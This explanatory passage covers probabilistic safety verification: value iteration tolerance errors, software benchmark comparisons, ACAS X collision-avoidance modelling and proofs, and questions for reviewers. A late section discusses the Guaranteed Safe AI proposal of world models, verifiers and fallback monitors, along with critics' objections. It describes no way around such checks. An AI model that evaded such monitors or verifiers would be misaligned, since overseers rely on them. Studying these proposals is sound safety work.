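For the machine under constant repair, let $B$ be 0 in N, 1/15 in D and 1 in F. From either working state, $B$ rises by an expected 1/150 per step, so a machine that starts in N fails within $n$ steps with probability at most $n/150$. This bound is 0.02 over three steps, where the true probability is 0.011, and 0.67 over 100 steps, where the true probability is 0.49.

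With continuous states, a program has to search for $B$. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compares such programs on shared test problems. One of the programs, PRoTECT, searches for a polynomial $B$. On a four-variable model of a heated building, it took 2.2 seconds to find a function showing that the failure probability over ten steps is at most about 0.0006. If a search fails, the system may still be safe.

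### When an iteration stops too early

Value iteration can give a badly wrong figure even for a small finite model when the model has no time limit. It repeats the backward recursion and usually stops once no value changes by more than a set tolerance. Suppose that at each step a system stays put with probability 0.999, wins with probability 0.0005 and loses with probability 0.0005. Its probability of eventually winning is 0.5. Starting from 0, the first round of value iteration gives 0.0005. With a tolerance of 0.001, that change is small enough for the program to stop and report 0.0005.

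A smaller tolerance reduces the error, but the error remains much larger than the tolerance. Each change is 0.999 times the one before, so the remaining changes add up to 999 times the latest one. A tolerance of $10^{-6}$ therefore leaves an error of about 0.001. This is dangerous when the analyst is computing a risk, because the result is too low. If "wins" is replaced by "fails" in the example, the program with the original, larger tolerance reports a risk of 0.0005 instead of 0.5.

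Standard software has returned answers with errors much larger than the tolerance it was given. Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, ran PRISM and Storm, two widely used programs for finite models, on a small example with a true answer of 0.75. With a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, both returned 0.7248.

Iterating from above as well as below solves this problem. In the example with 0.999, a second iteration starts with the value 1 in the undecided state. After one round the bounds are 0.0005 and 0.9995, and the wide gap shows that the computation is unfinished. The gap after $k$ rounds is $0.999^k$. Once it falls below 0.002, which takes about 6,200 rounds, the midpoint is within 0.001 of the true value. If the decision-maker can choose to wait forever, as in the example of switching off the degraded machine, the upper values may never fall to the true value, so programs merge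 the states where this is possible before iterating.

On the example that PRISM and Storm had got wrong, this two-sided method gave a correct answer but needed about 300,000 rounds. Quatmann and Katoen shortened the computation by also tracking the probability that the outcome is still undecided. After one step of the 0.999 example, the system has won with probability 0.0005 and is undecided with probability 0.999. An undecided system faces the same odds again, so the total probability of winning is $0.0005/(1-0.999)=0.5$, which is the exact answer after only one step. With several undecided states, this ratio differs between states, and its smallest and largest values provide the bounds. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) instead runs ordinary value iteration, guesses an upper bound just above the result and checks the guess, though difficult models can take many retries.

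A safety probability over a fixed number of steps doesn't have this problem, since the recursion runs for exactly that many rounds. PRISM-games, the multiplayer version of PRISM to which He and Parker added interval probabilities, likewise uses backward induction for finite horizons and value iteration for infinite ones, so for an infinite horizon it is worth checking which stopping rule was used.

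### How large a model the software can handle

For continuous systems, seven variables was about the limit in the 2025 comparison, and a computation that finished could still be useless.

| Model | Method | Grid cells | Main computation | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 7 variables | interval grid | 4,915,200 | 1.8 hours | below $10^{-10}$ |
| Vehicle, 7 variables | interval grid | 157,500 | 25 hours | 0 |
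| Building, reduced from 7 variables to 2 | grid on the reduced model | 9 million | 71 seconds | above 0.95 at best |

The vehicle's figure is zero because no grid cell lay entirely inside the target, so the program could not guarantee arrival from any cell. Model reduction clearly helps, but comparing the first and last rows doesn't isolate its effect. Abate and colleagues mention "confusion between implementations" about the correct equations for the seven-variable building, including whether it has a control input.

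The list of test problems also contains a 50-variable chain of integrators, but the 2025 runs used versions with two and three variables. The largest system Nazeri and colleagues tested in 2026 had four.

Simulation can handle more variables but estimates rare events poorly. In a model of two self-driving cars moving into the same lane, plain simulation estimated the collision probability at $7.9\times10^{-5}$. A second method, which copies the runs closest to a collision so that more runs end in a collision, gave $8.6\times10^{-5}$. When the cars could detect each other from further away, plain simulation gave zero and the second method gave $5.4\times10^{-7}$.

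### ACAS X, from model to cockpit

Checking the computation cannot show that the model is wrong. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) therefore requires developers to demonstrate that any formal model they use for verification is valid. This can take a lot of work even when the physics is simple, as it did for ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft.

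The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X to succeed TCAS II, which tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. TCAS II follows hand-written rules, whereas ACAS X looks up its advice in a table that engineers computed by solving an MDP. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) describe the design in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. The state consists of the aircraft's relative altitude, their climb rates, the time until they lose horizontal separation and the advisory already in force. A near collision has a very large penalty, and alerts and reversals have small ones to discourage unnecessary advisories. Engineers fill in the table before flight using dynamic programming, so the computer on board only has to estimate the state and look up the matching entries.

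To test the table, engineers simulated encounters with and without the avoidance system and compared the number of near collisions. They drew the encounters from a statistical model that MIT Lincoln Laboratory built from radar recordings of US airspace. This model is more detailed than the MDP used to compute the table, so the tests could reveal errors in the MDP, though not changes in the airspace since the recordings were made.

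Formal verification, by contrast, requires a proof that covers every encounter within stated assumptions. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin and colleagues (2015) worked out the region of positions and speeds in which a given advisory is safe. Their theorem, as stated in *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), is that the aircraft never collide if they start in that region and the system issues only advisories that are safe in this sense. When Jeannin and colleagues compared the region with a development version of ACAS X, they found cases where the actual advisory conflicted with the theorem. Such a case need not end in a collision, because the basic theorem requires each advisory to be safe without later correction, while the real system can issue another advisory. But it gives the engineers a specific entry to examine,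 which random simulation might never have reached.

The proof has assumptions too, such as how fast the pilot reacts. The first proofs restricted what the other aircraft could do, and *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes this restriction by treating the other aircraft as a second player. Researchers have also tried replacing the large tables with neural networks, which take less memory but may not always match the tables. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) verifies two simplified systems of this kind by overestimating where the aircraft can go. If the overestimate contains no near collision, none can happen as long as the model of the aircraft's motion holds.

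Pilot behaviour may be the weakest part of the model. Pilots must follow the current system's commands, but FAA figures reported by The Air Current show that only 65 per cent comply with commands to climb and 70 per cent with commands to descend, and fewer do so near the ground. Suppose an encounter ends in a collision with probability 0.001 if the pilot complies and 0.1 otherwise. Assuming full compliance gives a risk of 0.001, but with 65 per cent compliance the risk is about 0.036, or about 36 times as high. Refining the table's grid would not reveal this error.

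There is not yet any record of airline service against which to check the predicted risk. The aviation magazine AIN reports in *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) that the version for airliners is approved for European airspace, but that no airline had deployed it by June 2026. Because the rules require it only for entirely new aircraft types, a manager at the manufacturer ACSS expects it to enter service between 2035 and 2040. ACSS plans to certify a version for uncrewed aircraft in 2027.

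### When the requirement is wrong

On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. They were below the altitude at which TCAS II stops issuing alerts. Even an accurate safety figure for encounters above that altitude would leave this accident out. The National Transportation Safety Board has since asked the FAA to study lower cut-off altitudes for ACAS X. Congress has concentrated on receivers that show pilots the traffic around them. Funk (2026) reports in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* that by mid-November 2026 lawmakers had agreed to require these receivers on civilian aircraft but had not yet passed the bill.

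In the 2025 software comparison, the highest safety probability one program could guarantee for the four-variable building was 0.08, while another reached 0.97 and PRoTECT certified 0.999. Coarse grids explain part of the spread, but the programs also checked different requirements. The 0.08 was for keeping two temperatures within half a degree of 20°C for six steps, the 0.97 for keeping only one temperature there, and the 0.999 for avoiding a different set of temperatures over ten steps without any control. The starting temperatures printed for the 0.999 figure also lie outside the model's printed range, probably by mistake, so a reader cannot tell which starting temperatures the figure covers.

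An analyst can find errors in a formal requirement by checking whether it classifies past accidents and simulated runs as people would. If it counts an accident as a success or a harmless run as a failure, the requirement needs revision.

### Certifying AI against a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes giving AI systems guarantees of this type. In its scheme, a world model describes how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the model. An MDP with a safe set and a computed bound is a small instance of the scheme.

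Critics object that nobody can write an adequate model of the world in which a general AI system acts. Such a model would have to predict how people respond to persuasion or what a new molecule does in the body, and a proof about a poor model would mostly create false confidence. Supporters reply that the model doesn't have to predict everything. It can include an uncertainty set, and it can be limited to a single well-understood task, with a monitor that switches to a simple backup when observations contradict the model.

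The reply is convincing for narrow tasks. For open-ended ones, the set would probably have to be so wide that the guaranteed probability would be close to zero. A monitor helps only if the contradiction appears before the harm. ACAS X has only a handful of variables and draws on years of radar recordings, yet its engineers still have to guess what pilots will do.

### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer should begin with the requirement and leave the arithmetic until later, because an exact answer to the wrong question isn't worth checking.

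1. What event does the figure describe, over what horizon, and from which starting states? In one anaesthesia model from the 2025 comparison, the guaranteed probability was 0.9998 from the best start and 0.34 on average.
2. Which known accidents would not have counted as failures?
3. Which policy does the figure assume, and what does it assume about everyone else, including what they can see and whether they follow instructions?
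4. Where did the transition probabilities come from? Ask how many observations lie behind the rows that the policy uses most, how old they are, and what the state leaves out.
5. What is the lowest value of the figure over all the transition measures that the data allow?
6. Has anyone compared the model's predictions with data that played no part in building it or in choosing the policy?
7. Is the figure an estimate or a guaranteed bound? For a grid, ask for the lower and upper bounds. For an infinite horizon, ask for the stopping rule, and for a simulation, the number of runs and failures.
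8. Can someone else reproduce it with different software, starting from the written description alone?
9. What observation would invalidate the figure, and who is responsible for looking out for it?
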